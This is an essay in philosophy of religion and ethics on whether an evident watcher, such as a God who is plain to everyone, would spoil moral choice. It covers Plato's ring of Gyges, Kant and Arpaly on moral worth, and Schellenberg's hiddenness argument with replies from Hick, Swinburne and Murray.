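# Divine Hiddenness, Epistemic Distance and Moral Choice under an Evident Watcher

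## The question and its terms: acting well when a watcher is certain

Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether people act justly because they value justice or because somebody might catch them. The best-known early version of the question is the ring of Gyges, a story Glaucon tells Socrates in book 2 of Plato's *Republic*. A shepherd serving the king of Lydia climbs into a chasm and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He finds that turning the ring's setting inward makes him invisible and turning it outward makes him visible again. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne.

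Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He claims both men would end up stealing and killing as they pleased, because people behave justly only when they cannot do wrong safely. Glaucon does not believe this himself, but he argues it as strongly as he can because he wants Socrates to refute it and show that justice is worth having for its own sake. He says most people class justice with exercise and medicine, as a nuisance they accept for its benefits.

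Glaucon also proposes a test. A man known for being just receives honours and gifts, so nobody can tell whether he cares about justice or about the honours. Glaucon would therefore make everyone think the just man a villain, have him whipped and racked for it, and see whether he stays just until death. The test depends on giving the man an incentive to act unjustly, because a just man and a clever hypocrite act alike when justice is rewarded.

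If instead no ring could hide anyone, and everyone knew that somebody saw and repaid whatever they did, the just act would always be in a person's self-interest too. People might behave impeccably, but nobody could run Glaucon's test on them, and it is hard to say what their good behaviour would show or whether it would deserve any admiration.

### The right act and the right reason

A man alone in a station waiting room finds a wallet full of cash and hands it in at the ticket office. A month later he finds another, under a camera and beside a sign saying that guards watch the screens, and he hands that one in too. Both owners get their money back, and returning the wallet is the right thing to do both times, but his reasons may differ. He may be thinking about the owner, about the fact that keeping the money would be theft, or about the guards.

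The moral worth of an action depends on the person's reason for doing it. Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, defines it as the extent to which a person deserves moral praise or blame for an action. She separates it from the action's moral desirability, which is whether the action is right and how good or bad it is. In her example, two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because an accountant recommended it. The gifts are equally desirable, but the givers do not deserve the same praise.

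The accountant's client acts from prudence, which means acting for one's own long-term interest. The standard example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in which a merchant charges everyone the same price, even a child. His customers get honest service, but that is not evidence of honest principles, since his own advantage required the policy. Kant doesn't consider prudence a vice, and he even counts looking after one's own happiness as an indirect duty, but he thinks acting from prudence earns no moral credit.

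Kant observes that someone who tells the truth from duty finds the reason in the act itself, while someone who tells it out of worry about the consequences must first work out what they are likely to be. Similarly, a prudent person who finds the wallet has to check the ceiling for cameras. If a watcher were certain, he would no longer need to check.

Philosophers disagree about which reasons earn credit. Kant holds that only acts done from duty have true moral worth, so a naturally sympathetic person who helps others because it pleases him acts amiably, but his act has no such worth. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023) describes the two camps in the present debate. For one, someone who finds a wallet earns credit only if he returns it because returning it is right. For the other, he earns credit by responding to whatever makes the act right, such as the owner's need,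 even if he never thinks of it as his duty.

Arpaly defends the second view with the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps the slave Jim escape while believing that he is doing wrong. On her reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person, and that is enough to make him praiseworthy. Tal and Tierney think that both kinds of motive can affect an act's worth.

The camps agree that doing right by accident deserves no moral credit, and they count right acts done from self-interest as accidents. Their reason for doing so matters a good deal here. One explanation is that selfish motives don't reliably lead to right acts. Tal and Tierney give the case of a professor who grants generous extensions during a pandemic because she wants good student evaluations. In many other circumstances, the same wish would lead her to inflate grades or cancel classes.

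Unreliable motives are an awkward explanation of why the grocer's fair prices are accidental if there is an all-seeing judge, because prudence would then lead to the right act every time. Arpaly's explanation does not depend on reliability. She imagines a world where an invisible hand makes the profit motive always produce right actions, and finds that the grocer's fair prices still look accidental, because his reasons have nothing to do with what makes fair pricing right. An all-seeing judge would have the same effect as that invisible hand. Someone who explains the accident by unreliability can still reply that the grocer would cheat if the hand were removed, which raises the same issue as Glaucon's ring.

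A watched act need not have a prudent motive. The man who returns a wallet under a camera may not have noticed the camera, or may have noticed it and thought only of the owner. The camera gives him an additional reason to return the wallet without removing the reasons he already had. Whether the additional reason tends to displace the others is a question about psychology. Glaucon's complaint is only that when a man is watched, other people can no longer tell which reason he acted on.

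Returning a lost wallet reveals little about a person's motive. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets were handed in at institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries. The researchers recorded whether the person who received each wallet contacted its owner. According to the University of Michigan, whose researchers took part, 40% did so when the wallet held no money, 51% when it held a small sum and 72% when it held a large one. Scientific American notes that the team tried the large sum, about $94, in only three countries. If people acted only from the crudest kind of prudence, we would expect them to return wallets less often as the sum increased.

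The New Daily's *Would you return a lost wallet* (2019) reports that the team's research assistants also noted whether co-workers, guards or cameras could have seen the handover, and that this made no difference to whether people returned the wallet. This is weak evidence about the effect of being watched. The experimenters did not assign cameras at random, so the places with cameras may have differed in other ways. Every recipient had also just taken the wallet directly from a stranger, so at least one person knew who had it.

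Maréchal's explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that this dislike can outweigh the appeal of the money. This motive is hard to classify, because a man who returns a wallet to protect his opinion of himself is not afraid of the guards but may not be thinking about the owner either. Adeimantus, another of Plato's brothers, describes a similar motive in *The Republic*. He says that if parents taught children what injustice does to the soul, "every one would have been his own watchman". Such a person would also act from fear, because he would be afraid of harbouring a great evil in himself.

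### Being able to do wrong

Deserving credit for an act seems to require both a good reason and the possibility of having done otherwise. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, made this possibility central to his explanation of why a good God might allow evil. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* explains his notion of morally significant freedom, the ability to choose freely between doing good and doing evil. It describes people who can choose freely between two good acts but could not choose a bad one even if they wanted to. On Plantinga's view, they lack morally significant freedom and deserve no praise, just as a robot deserves none for putting a can in the recycling bin when it is programmed to.

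Plantinga assumes that a free act is one that no earlier causes determine. Philosophers who think earlier causes can determine a free act have less reason to accept his conclusion. Some who share his assumption still deny that doing good requires the ability to do evil.

### What an evident God bundles together

When people imagine a God who is as plain as the sun, they usually imagine several things at once. Adeimantus takes the bundle apart. He has a clever young man wonder whether to be unjust in secret, and has an objector warn him that "the gods cannot be deceived". The young man's answers attack four separate facts:

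1. The watcher exists. Perhaps, the young man says, there are no gods.
2. It sees what people do. Perhaps there are gods, but they take no interest in human affairs, and then there is no point in hiding from them.
3. It rewards and punishes. The poets say that prayers and sacrifices can turn the gods from their purpose, so the unjust man can keep his gains and spend some of them on offerings.
4. People are sure of all this. The young man knows about the gods only from tradition and from the poets, who are also the ones who say that the gods take bribes.

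A watcher is an agent that observes what people do, and an enforcer is a watcher that also rewards or punishes what it sees. Either one is evident when ordinary people cannot reasonably doubt it. The God of the thought experiment is an evident enforcer, but the facts that make it one need not occur together. A creator indifferent to human beings, as in some versions of deism, might exist beyond all doubt and enforce nothing. People can also be sure that a judge exists but unsure what it will do to them.

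The certainty is a fact about people, while the other three facts are about the watcher. A dummy camera affects the finder's reasoning just as a working one does if he believes it is real. A working camera that nobody suspects has no effect on his reasoning, though it may greatly affect what happens to him afterwards. So an argument that an evident God would spoil moral choice is an argument about what people would believe. It should specify which belief would spoil it, since believing that someone sees is different from believing that someone will punish.

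### Two worries

Writers on this subject often conflate two worries about an evident enforcer. The first is that people might lose the freedom to do wrong, because punishment would be so certain and terrible that nobody could bring themselves to choose it. The second concerns motive. People might still be able to do wrong but do right only from fear or hope, and then their good acts would have no moral worth. The two worries are easy to confuse because both lead to the conclusion that nobody deserves credit.

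Freedom to do wrong and a good motive can each exist without the other. Suppose a man finds a wallet in a waiting room where the camera certainly works and the penalty for theft is a modest fine. He is still free to pocket the wallet, but if he hands it in only because of the fine, he earns no moral credit. Now suppose the penalty is so dreadful that he could not bring himself to risk it, but it never enters his head because he is already on his way to the ticket office, thinking of the owner. His motive is as good as anybody's, but by Plantinga's standard he lacks morally significant freedom, since he could not have kept the wallet.

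Each worry also calls for different evidence and a different remedy. One person who steals while certain of punishment disproves the claim that such stealing is impossible, but the case doesn't show why everyone else refrained. A milder penalty would restore people's ability to do wrong, but it might do little for their motives, since even a small reward can become the reason for acting. The worry about motive doesn't depend on punishment, because a watcher who merely approves and disapproves still gives people somebody to please.

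The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* lists two separate concerns among the reasons God might have for leaving someone without belief. Belief might thwart the person's moral freedom or development, or the person's openness to God might rest on a bad motive, such as fear of punishment or a wish for a parent's approval.

That list belongs to the debate over divine hiddenness. The phrase can refer to the distress of believers who feel that God is absent, but in recent philosophy it mostly refers to an argument for atheism that J. L. Schellenberg put forward in 1993. He argued that a loving God would not stay hidden from people who are willing to believe, and that some willing people do not believe. John Hick, Richard Swinburne and Michael Murray answer that an evident God would take away the choice to do wrong. The same question arises about a superintelligence, an AI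 system far more capable than any human in nearly every field, because none of the four facts requires the watcher to be divine. Such a system could observe people and reward or punish what they do, and it could be evident to everyone or stay hidden.

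## Schellenberg: a loving God would not stay hidden from the willing

J. L. Schellenberg's parents were evangelical Christians, and his father hoped he would become an evangelist. He told Moon (2018), in *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, that he began to question his faith when a first-year university course on the beginnings of Christianity made the gospels look much less reliable than he had assumed. After a long period of doubt, he came to think that there is no God. He tried to explain to the friends and relatives who wanted him back that returning would mean breaking his commitment to the truth.

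His argument is about people in roughly that position, who neither believe in God nor resist God. He calls their situation divine hiddenness, but he doesn't mean the phrase literally, since only a God who exists could hide. Weidner, in *Divine Hiddenness*, notes that theists have also used the phrase for the limits of what people can understand about God, which doesn't imply that anyone lacks belief.

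Moon gives the version of the argument in Schellenberg's book *The Hiddenness Argument* (2015). Slightly reworded, it goes as follows:

1. A perfectly loving God would always be open to a personal relationship with every finite person.
2. If God were always open in that way, there would never be any nonresistant nonbelief.
3. So if there is a perfectly loving God, there is no nonresistant nonbelief.
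4. There is nonresistant nonbelief, or there has been some in the past.
5. So there is no perfectly loving God.
6. If there is no perfectly loving God, there is no God.
7. So there is no God.

Nonresistant nonbelief is a lack of belief in God in someone who can relate to God and is not resisting God. Schellenberg thinks we know by observation that it exists, and that the argument's other premises are necessary truths that follow from what love, relationship and God are. If he is right about those premises, one nonresistant nonbeliever at any time in history would be enough for the argument to succeed.

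In *Divine Hiddenness*, Schellenberg starts with what love involves, while the better-known argument from evil starts with suffering and the question of why a good God would permit it. He doesn't claim that hiddenness is bad, and says that even a good thing could disprove God's existence if God's existence ruled it out. So a critic who finds some benefit in hiddenness must also show that a loving God would give up openness to get that benefit.

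### What openness requires

Schellenberg holds that love is more than benevolence. A benevolent stranger can pay for a child's schooling without wanting to meet her, but a loving parent wants to know her and values knowing her for its own sake. He infers that a perfectly loving God would always be open to a relationship with anyone capable of one. By his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being open to someone means never doing or failing to do anything that would put a relationship out of her reach if she tried to have one.

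Openness doesn't require pursuing anybody. Imagine a mother whose grown son lives in another city. She is still open to him if she waits for him to ring, stays away so as not to smother him, or goes quiet for a while after a quarrel to make a point. She is still open if he changes his number and asks her not to write, and she sadly accepts it. She is not open if she moves house, leaves no address and lets him think she is dead, because he then can't reach her however much he wants to talk. Schellenberg (2008), in *What Divine Hiddenness Reveals*, asks what loving mother, husband or friend would ever do such a thing if she or he could help it, and adds that God can always help it.

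Some critics think a parent is the wrong model for God's love. A grandparent can love distant descendants she will never meet, and a reconstructive surgeon can do a patient good without becoming his friend. Daniel Howard-Snyder (2006), in an encyclopedia article also called *Hiddenness of God*, reports doubts about these comparisons, on the grounds that benevolence such as the surgeon's isn't love and that religious people themselves compare God's love to a mother's.

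Other critics hold that God is beyond human categories and so is neither loving nor unloving. Schellenberg answers that God, if there is one, is the greatest possible person, and that a person who loved perfectly would be greater than one who didn't. Weidner points out that a successful argument against this conception of God proves less if believers don't share it. But a God who hides to protect people's moral choices is presumably a person who cares about them, so anyone who explains hiddenness this way can't easily claim that God is beyond love.

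### Why the willing cannot simply believe

Schellenberg argues that a God who is open to a personal relationship with someone would make sure that she believes God exists, because both parties to such a relationship know they are in it. Nobody can thank God, ask for forgiveness or feel forgiven by God without believing that God exists.

Schellenberg thinks that trying to believe is not enough for a nonbeliever who wants the relationship, because he sees belief as an involuntary tendency to see the world a certain way. If you were offered a fortune to believe that there is a horse in the next room, you could say that there is one and even put out some hay, but without evidence you would not believe it. Likewise, someone who finds the evidence for God weak can pray and go to church but cannot decide to be convinced. If God could supply better evidence and doesn't, then God has put the relationship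 out of that person's reach, as the mother did when she left no address.

Schellenberg suggests that God could give better evidence through private religious experiences, adjusted in strength to each person's needs. Critics often picture God writing messages in the stars and object that this would be crude or overbearing, but the evidence need not be spectacular. Schellenberg compares God's presence to a light that may grow brighter or dimmer but stays on unless people close their eyes. God's presence makes a relationship possible, and each person decides whether to begin one.

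Schellenberg's argument requires less than the thought experiment of a God as plain as the sun. It requires willing people to believe that God exists, but they could still be able to doubt it, and they need not believe anything about punishment.

### From blameless to nonresistant

In his first book on the subject, *Divine Hiddenness and Human Reason* (1993), Schellenberg argued from "reasonable" or "inculpable" nonbelief, meaning nonbelief that is not the person's fault. In 2007 he changed the term to "nonresistant", and he has since called the earlier focus on fault a mistake. He explains that he had used blamelessness only as a convenient sign that a person was not resisting God, but some readers took him to mean that God would be revealed only to the blameless.

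The new wording avoids an objection to the old one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God's Existence*, Douglas Henry argued in 2001 that the question of God's existence is so important that a reasonable nonbeliever would investigate it thoroughly. Since hardly any nonbelievers have done so, he suspected that there are no reasonable ones. Henry may be right that a woman with three children and two jobs who has never got round to the question ought to have looked into it, but she hasn't shut God out.

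As Schellenberg describes it, a person resists God when she wants to live as she likes without considering God's view and acts to serve that wish, for example by avoiding believers, investigating carelessly, or letting her mind drift away from the question. Careless investigation is therefore resistance if she is careless because she would rather not find God, but not if she is merely busy. The drawback of this definition is that resistance is hard to see from outside, since two people who have read equally little may differ only in their motives.

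Schellenberg makes an exception for resisters largely as a concession to his opponents. He doubts that God would give people the freedom to resist.

### The nonresistant

Schellenberg distinguishes four kinds of nonresistant nonbeliever:

- Former believers, who examined the evidence honestly and lost a faith they would have liked to keep. If they are resisting anything, it is the loss of their belief.
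- Lifelong seekers, who look for God and never find enough to convince them.
- Converts to nontheistic religions, whose search has led them to a way of seeing the world that, if there is a God, is badly misleading.
- Isolated nontheists, who live in a time or place where nobody has the idea of a personal creator. Prehistoric hunter-gatherers are his usual example.

He thinks each group also supports its own argument, based on a part of God's character other than love. It is hard to see, for instance, why a faithful God would leave former believers unable to regain their faith despite trying, or why a truthful God would let a convert's whole outlook rest on an error.

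The isolated nontheists are the hardest to explain away, because nobody can resist a God she has never conceived of. But on Howard-Snyder's reading, Schellenberg counts people as able to relate to God only if they have the concept of God, or at least the materials for constructing it. A critic could say that some early humans had neither, so the argument doesn't apply to them. It would still apply to anyone who had the ideas of a person, a maker and a parent but never combined them, and it is hard to believe there were no such people.

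Schellenberg also points out that the secular West has hundreds of millions of nonbelievers, and he considers it vanishingly unlikely that all of them were already resisting God when they first became able to relate to God.

### Goods that hiddenness might serve

Most critics who accept that these people exist look for some good that God achieves by leaving them without belief. Schellenberg's 1993 book examined about fifteen such proposals and rejected them all, and critics have since added more. They include the freedom to choose what is bad, the chance to look for God together with other people, and the longing that God's absence can produce. Schellenberg has two answers that he thinks work against nearly any proposal of this kind.

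One of Schellenberg's replies to the claim that hiddenness serves some good is that people could have that good inside a relationship with God. If God is infinitely rich and resourceful, there is always more to find out, and believers can face hard choices, help one another and grow morally at every stage. If some good seems to need God's absence, Schellenberg points to what Christian writers call the dark night of the soul, in which a believer still has grounds for belief but no longer feels God's presence. God could withdraw in this way from anyone who had become complacent or presumptuous, without making the relationship impossible. He thinks that if we knew nothing of religious tradition, we would obviously expect a perfectly loving God to let every willing person know God and sometimes withdraw, rather than leave many willing people with no chance to begin a relationship.

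When Moon asked Schellenberg for the strongest objection to the argument, he picked one by Andrew Cullison. Cullison argues that someone who dies to save others while believing that death is the end seems nobler than someone who expects a happy afterlife, and that people who believe in God are less likely to think death is the end. Schellenberg replies that courage depends on fear, and that belief in an afterlife does little to reduce the fear of dying, just as the promise of a better salary does little for someone miserable about leaving home. He adds that Jesus felt forsaken on the cross and yet was praying to God, so a believer can make a noble sacrifice too.

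Schellenberg's reply is good on courage, but it doesn't fully answer Cullison. We admire the sacrifice partly for how frightening it was and partly for what the person thought she was giving up. A terrified believer may be just as brave as a terrified atheist, but only the believer expects to get her life back. The dark night can't remove that difference, since it takes away the feeling of God's presence but not her belief. So Schellenberg's answer works best for goods that depend on how God's absence feels, and is weaker for goods that belief itself would prevent.

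His other answer is that a relationship with God, if there is a God, would be the greatest good a human being could have, so it makes no sense for God to sacrifice it for some other good. Critics can reply that God sacrifices only part of it, by delaying its start, and that the delay may improve what comes afterwards. Schellenberg finds it hard to see how believing in God could harm the long-term prospects of someone who is already willing and perhaps searching. Many people whom churches count as having a relationship with God are no better prepared for one than such a person.

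In *Divine hiddenness and the problem of no greater goods* (2021), Luke Teeninga replies that a lesser good may produce more value overall, even if getting it means doing without a greater good for a time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person lives for a thousand years and each year of relationship with God is worth 10. God stays hidden for the first twenty years, which gives her some strength of character worth 1 a year from then on. She loses 200 and gains 980, so she is better off even though the strength of character is worth only a tenth as much as the relationship in any given year. So even if a relationship with God is the greatest good, part of it may be worth less than a large enough amount of a lesser good.

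The calculation would fail if each year with God had infinite value, or if the hiding never ended. It also assumes that hiding is the only way to get the extra good, so Teeninga's point doesn't answer the objection that people could have the same good within the relationship. Schellenberg could also object to adding up totals at all. He insists that his argument rests on how love behaves, not on how badly off nonbelievers are, and we might think less of the mother who left no address even if her son became more self-reliant. Still, Teeninga seems right that Schellenberg's critics can admit that a relationship with God is the greatest good without having to accept his argument.

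### Objections that do not depend on any such good

Some critics deny that there are any nonresistant nonbelievers. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards thought that everyone has enough light to know God and that nonbelievers miss it because of faults they have brought on themselves. Ebrahim Azadegan gives a more psychological account, in which wrongdoing produces desires that God would forbid, and these desires bias people against the evidence. Miles Andrews cites research showing that we are bad at predicting our own reactions to evidence, so someone who sincerely says a sign from God would convince him may be wrong.

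These points should make us less sure whether particular people, perhaps including ourselves, are resisting God. But to defeat the argument this way, a critic has to show that every nonbeliever in history was resisting. Former believers who long to believe again seem, if anything, biased in God's favour, and an account of how people evade the evidence does not fit those who never had the idea of God.

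Other critics think a person can have a relationship with someone without believing that they exist. In another of Cullison's examples, Bob falls in love with Julie online, then learns how well computer programs can imitate conversation and stops believing that she exists. He keeps writing to her in the hope that she does, and she turns out to be real. Trent Dougherty and Ted Poston imagine two prisoners who tap on a shared wall, neither sure that the taps from the other side come from a person. Howard-Snyder describes a similar option for religion, in which a person accepts that God exists and acts on it without being convinced. Acceptance is voluntary, so it would avoid the problem that nobody can believe at will.

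Schellenberg responds that a God who settled for this would be settling for second best. It also matters that Bob has messages to answer and the prisoners have taps to listen to, while the isolated nontheists have nothing they could recognise as a message from God. Terence Cuneo argues that they might relate to God without knowing it, for example by caring for other people. That may be valuable, but it isn't the conscious relationship that Schellenberg thinks love seeks.

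The remaining objection is that God may have reasons for hiding that we couldn't expect to know. Schellenberg answers that if perfect love entails constant openness, there can't be any such reasons, known or unknown, so anyone who raises the objection is assuming that his case for openness has failed. This reply is fair, but it protects his argument only to the extent that we are sure that perfect love entails such openness. Anyone who finds that claim merely plausible should admit that God may have reasons she hasn't thought of.

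### What the reply from moral choice has to show

Hick, Swinburne and Murray propose that the good in question is moral choice. Murray, for example, thinks that an evident God's threats would coerce people. To answer Schellenberg, they have to show that the ordinary belief in God that a relationship requires would harm moral choice, not just that some imaginable God would be overwhelming. If the harm comes from something else, such as how near God feels, how terrible the punishment is or how certain it seems, God could change that without taking away people's belief. A God who was vague about punishment would still be available to anyone who wanted a relationship.

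They also have to account for people who already believe. Most believers seem to choose between right and wrong every day, and if their belief does them no moral harm, it is unclear why it would harm a willing nonbeliever. Perhaps belief is safe only while it is shaky or while other people doubt it, but that is a claim about how certainty affects people and needs evidence.

Finally, the loss to moral choice must be serious enough to justify the years without God. Being unable to do wrong would be a large loss, but having an extra, selfish reason to do right would be a smaller one. A defender would have to explain why a loving God would keep away from a willing person to prevent that smaller loss.

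## Hick, Swinburne and Murray: an evident God would take away the choice to do wrong

To answer Schellenberg, a defender of hiddenness has to explain how an evident God would spoil moral choice. John Hick, Richard Swinburne and Michael Murray all think that an evident God would leave people too little freedom, but for different reasons. Hick thinks people who met God face to face would be overwhelmed by his goodness and power. Swinburne thinks wrongdoing would become so obviously foolish that it would stop being tempting. Murray thinks an evident God would coerce people, much as a mugger with a gun does.

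### Hick's epistemic distance

Hick (1922–2012), a British philosopher of religion, argued for God's distance as part of his explanation of why a good God would allow evil. Christians who follow Augustine have traditionally blamed evil on a fall, in which God's perfect creatures misused their free will and rebelled. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick*, Hick found this unbelievable because a creature living face to face with limitless power and goodness would find the idea of rebelling absurd. If the creature lived at some distance from God, rebellion would be easy to understand, but then circumstances would be "weighted against the creature" and nobody could blame it much.

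Hick preferred an idea he found in Irenaeus, an early Church Father, that God made people immature so that they would gradually become good by dealing with real difficulties. He thought that goodness acquired in this way was worth the suffering involved. In *The Problem of Evil*, Hick (1963) treats human beings as more like children than pets, because parents want their children to grow up as well as to enjoy themselves. He says that sceptics instead picture God as a man building a cage for a pet, which ought to be as comfortable as possible.

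Hick held that people can develop like this only if they start with some independence from God, so God created them at an "epistemic distance". This is a gap in knowledge that leaves people free not to be aware of God. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976) explains the distance as ambiguity in the world, which doesn't force anyone to recognize that God exists.

One of Hick's parables illustrates the idea, although he wrote it to show that religious claims can be true or false. Two men travel the same road, and one believes it leads to a Celestial City while the other believes it leads nowhere. They have the same experiences on the way, but the believer takes them as trials that prepare him for the city, and his companion sees no larger meaning in them. Nothing on the road shows which of them is right, and they find out only when they turn the last corner.

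For Hick, faith is the way the believer experiences the road. The believer doesn't infer from evidence that there is a city, and nothing on the journey compels him to see the road as he does. If he is right about the city, the ambiguity ends when he arrives, so Hick's God does not hide forever. That helps Hick against Schellenberg, because the good that hiding produces can outweigh the lost years with God only if there are enough years afterwards.

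Hick hoped that God would eventually win everyone over, and he disliked the traditional division of humanity between heaven and hell. His argument therefore can't depend on fear of damnation. On his view, an evident God would endanger freedom even if everyone knew that God would never hurt them.

Trakakis (2007), in *An epistemically distant God*, reports that commentators have given three accounts of the freedom that epistemic distance protects: the freedom to believe that God exists, the freedom to choose between good and evil, and the freedom to enter a personal relationship with God.

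The freedom to believe looks like the weakest candidate. If belief is involuntary, as Schellenberg's example of the horse in the next room suggests, ambiguous evidence makes people more likely to end up with different beliefs but doesn't let them choose what to believe. Hick could say that experiencing a road as a pilgrimage isn't quite the same as holding a belief, but people probably can't choose how a road strikes them either. It's also unclear why anyone would miss this freedom. We can't help believing that other people exist, and we are no less free in our dealings with them.

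Hick did insist on the freedom to choose between good and evil. In 1963 he replied to J. L. Mackie's argument that God could have made people who always freely choose the good. Hick said such people would be like a patient acting out a hypnotist's suggestions, who feels free but isn't free in relation to the hypnotist. This does not explain why God has to hide, since an evident God need not plant suggestions in anybody. The explanation would have to be that nobody could seriously consider rebelling against a God they could see.

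Hick's objection to the traditional story also raises a problem for his own. He said that a creature living at a distance from God would hardly be to blame for going wrong, and his theory puts everyone at that distance. Hick partly accepts this, agreeing that God shares responsibility for evil. Some critics go further. *The Theodicy of John Hick* (1998), a dissertation defending him, lists among their charges that epistemic distance negates moral freedom.

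Trakakis concludes that Hick really has in mind the freedom to enter a relationship. This fits Hick's 1963 remark that only persons can become children of God by a "free and uncompelled response to his love". But Trakakis also argues that this freedom doesn't require an epistemically distant God. He might be right, since you can be certain that your neighbour exists and would like to be your friend without being compelled to befriend her.

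Hick could say that God is not much like a neighbour, because infinite goodness would attract people too strongly for them to hold back, but his own life makes this hard to accept. At eighteen he had a religious experience on the top deck of a bus in Hull, and he later described a reality pressing in on him that was "irresistibly attractive". He also called it a liberating invitation and remembered entering the Christian faith with great joy. If his response was free, then people can respond freely to a God of whom they are vividly aware, and epistemic distance would hardly be needed to protect that freedom.

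### Swinburne: wrongdoing that tempts nobody

Swinburne, another British philosopher, is plainly concerned with the choice between right and wrong, which he thinks is valuable in itself. Paytas (2019) summarises his argument in *Of Providence and Puppet Shows*. If God gave everyone decisive evidence of his existence, people would know that a perfectly just and all-powerful God existed. Such a God would presumably punish wrongdoers and reward those who avoided wrongdoing, especially after making the truth so clear. Everyone would then want to avoid wrongdoing, both for their long-term interest and to please God, and these desires would overwhelm any temptation to do wrong. Swinburne thinks losing the choice between right and wrong would be worse than missing whatever good the evidence would do.

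Temptation matters to Swinburne because without it there is nothing to choose between. If a banknote were lying on the live rail of an underground line, hardly anyone who saw it would feel torn between greed and safety, and we wouldn't admire the self-control of the passengers who left it there. Swinburne thinks that if God were evident, every chance of dishonest gain would seem this dangerous, and so would hardly tempt us.

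As Paytas notes, the argument assumes that God wouldn't also change basic human desires. God could in principle offset the fear of punishment by making people greedier or crueller. It would be strange for a loving God to do that, so the assumption is reasonable, but it means that Swinburne's conclusion depends on how strong our desires happen to be compared with our prudence. Many things that are plainly bad for us still tempt us, and people who firmly believe in God still sin, so the claim that certainty would overcome every temptation needs evidence.

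Schellenberg has another reply, which would work even if nobody could do wrong. He points out that people can fail to choose the good for its own sake either by choosing the bad or by choosing the good for a selfish reason. An evident God might prevent bad choices but wouldn't dictate anyone's reasons, so people could still become better by learning to do right for the right reason. This is a fair answer to anyone who defends hiddenness for the sake of moral growth. It doesn't fully answer Swinburne, because he also values the choice between right and wrong for itself, and that choice would still be gone.

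### Murray and the mugger

Murray gave the most detailed version in "Coercion and the Hiddenness of God" (1993) and developed it in "Deus Absconditus" ("The Hidden God", 2002). Lovering's "Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance" (2004) quotes the later paper at length and explains its assumptions.

Like Plantinga, Murray thinks God allows evil for the sake of morally significant freedom, not just any freedom of choice. He thinks this freedom is very good because it lets people form their own characters, and so become lovers and imitators of God or the opposite. People aren't responsible for a character that is forced on them.

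He then claims that "making us powerfully aware" of God's existence would coerce at least many people into obeying God. He doesn't need this to be true of everyone. He also thinks that both threats and offers can be overpowering, so the prospect of missing eternal happiness could have the same effect as the prospect of hell, though most of his examples are threats.

In Murray's main example, a mugger sticks a gun in his back and says he will shoot unless Murray hands over his money. Murray would hand it over, and he regards this as a clear case of coercion. He could still say no, but the mugger has put him in a position where saying no isn't worth considering.

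According to Murray, a threat coerces a person into an act when it gives her a desire that makes every other option ineligible. An option is ineligible for her when another course of action is so compelling that she cannot reasonably choose that option.

The word "reasonably" makes this weaker than it might first appear. A mugging victim can refuse, and a very brave or reckless one might, whereas someone who is hypnotised, or whose arm a stronger person is moving, can't do otherwise at all. Murray claims that refusing the mugger would make no sense for an ordinary person. That is enough to rule out praise, since nobody would call Murray generous for giving the mugger his wallet. It is less clear that it also takes away a person's freedom to do wrong, because someone who makes an unreasonable choice has still made one.

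### What makes a threat compelling

Murray thinks three things determine how compelling a threat is. Threat strength is how bad the harm seems to the person under threat, so a threat to shoot her is stronger than a threat to punch her on the nose. Threat imminence is how strongly she expects the harm to follow. Wantonness, which the 2002 paper calls threat indifference, is her disposition to disregard her own well-being when threatened. The pressure on her rises with strength and imminence and falls with wantonness.

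Spiegel (2024), in a lecture on divine hiddenness, explains that Murray divides imminence into three kinds. The mugger can illustrate all of them:

- Probabilistic imminence is how likely the harm is. A mugger who always shoots people who refuse is more frightening than one who usually runs away.
- Temporal imminence is how soon the harm will come. If the mugger promised to come back and shoot you in thirty years, you might keep your money and take your chances.
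- Epistemic imminence is how clear the threat is. The mugger might mumble something that could be a threat, with a bulge in his pocket that could be a gun.

If God wants people to have morally significant freedom, something has to weaken the threat of hell. Murray looks for it by elimination. God has not reduced the strength of the threat, because no threat could be stronger than eternal damnation. God has not made people wanton enough to ignore it, and doing so would be wrong, since caring about your own well-being is good. The probability of punishment isn't low either, because scripture is clear that the wicked who reject God will suffer. God has delayed punishment until after death, which helps a little, but Murray thinks the delay is not enough on its own.

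That leaves the clarity of the threat. *One Kind of Response to Divine Hiddenness* (2013), a page for a philosophy class, quotes Murray's conclusion that God reduces the threat "by making the existence of the threat epistemically ambiguous". If God's existence were plainer, Murray says, we would be in much the same position as a robbery victim, and few people would be reckless enough to resist. He thinks people who complain that God is hidden are complaining about this ambiguity.

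Murray's elimination depends heavily on one religious tradition. He treats the strength of the threat as fixed because traditional Christianity teaches that hell is eternal. Schellenberg asks what a perfectly loving God would do, and such a God would presumably decide what the penalty was. God could then reduce the threat instead of hiding it, just as a mugger who worried about frightening people could put the gun away instead of turning off the street lights. For Christians who share Hick's hope that everyone will be saved, there is no threat of hell for God to hide.

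Murray also relies on the Bible to show that the wicked are certain to be punished, but a reader who trusts the Bible will find the threat clear as well as certain. In *Examining Objections to the Problem of Divine Hiddenness* (2016), Dane Olsen asks why God has revealed anything to anyone if revelation does so much damage. The Bible describes many people to whom God spoke, and Murray presumably would not say that they all lost their moral freedom.

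### How much doubt would be enough

A person who isn't sure that a threat is real will also think the harm less likely, so it is hard to separate how clear a threat is from how probable it seems. It is therefore natural to suppose that God's hiding works by lowering the probability that people assign to being punished. An example with invented numbers illustrates what this would involve.

Suppose a woman can get something worth 100 to her by doing wrong, and the penalty, if there is one, is a loss of 10,000. Her expected loss is the penalty multiplied by how likely she thinks it is. If she is 90% sure of the penalty, she expects to lose 9,000 for a gain of 100, so doing wrong would be foolish. If she thinks the chance is 0.5%, her expected loss is only 50, which is less than she would gain.

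| How likely she thinks the penalty is | Expected loss | Expected result of doing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | −8,900 |
| 50% | 5,000 | −4,900 |
| 1% | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 50 | +50 |

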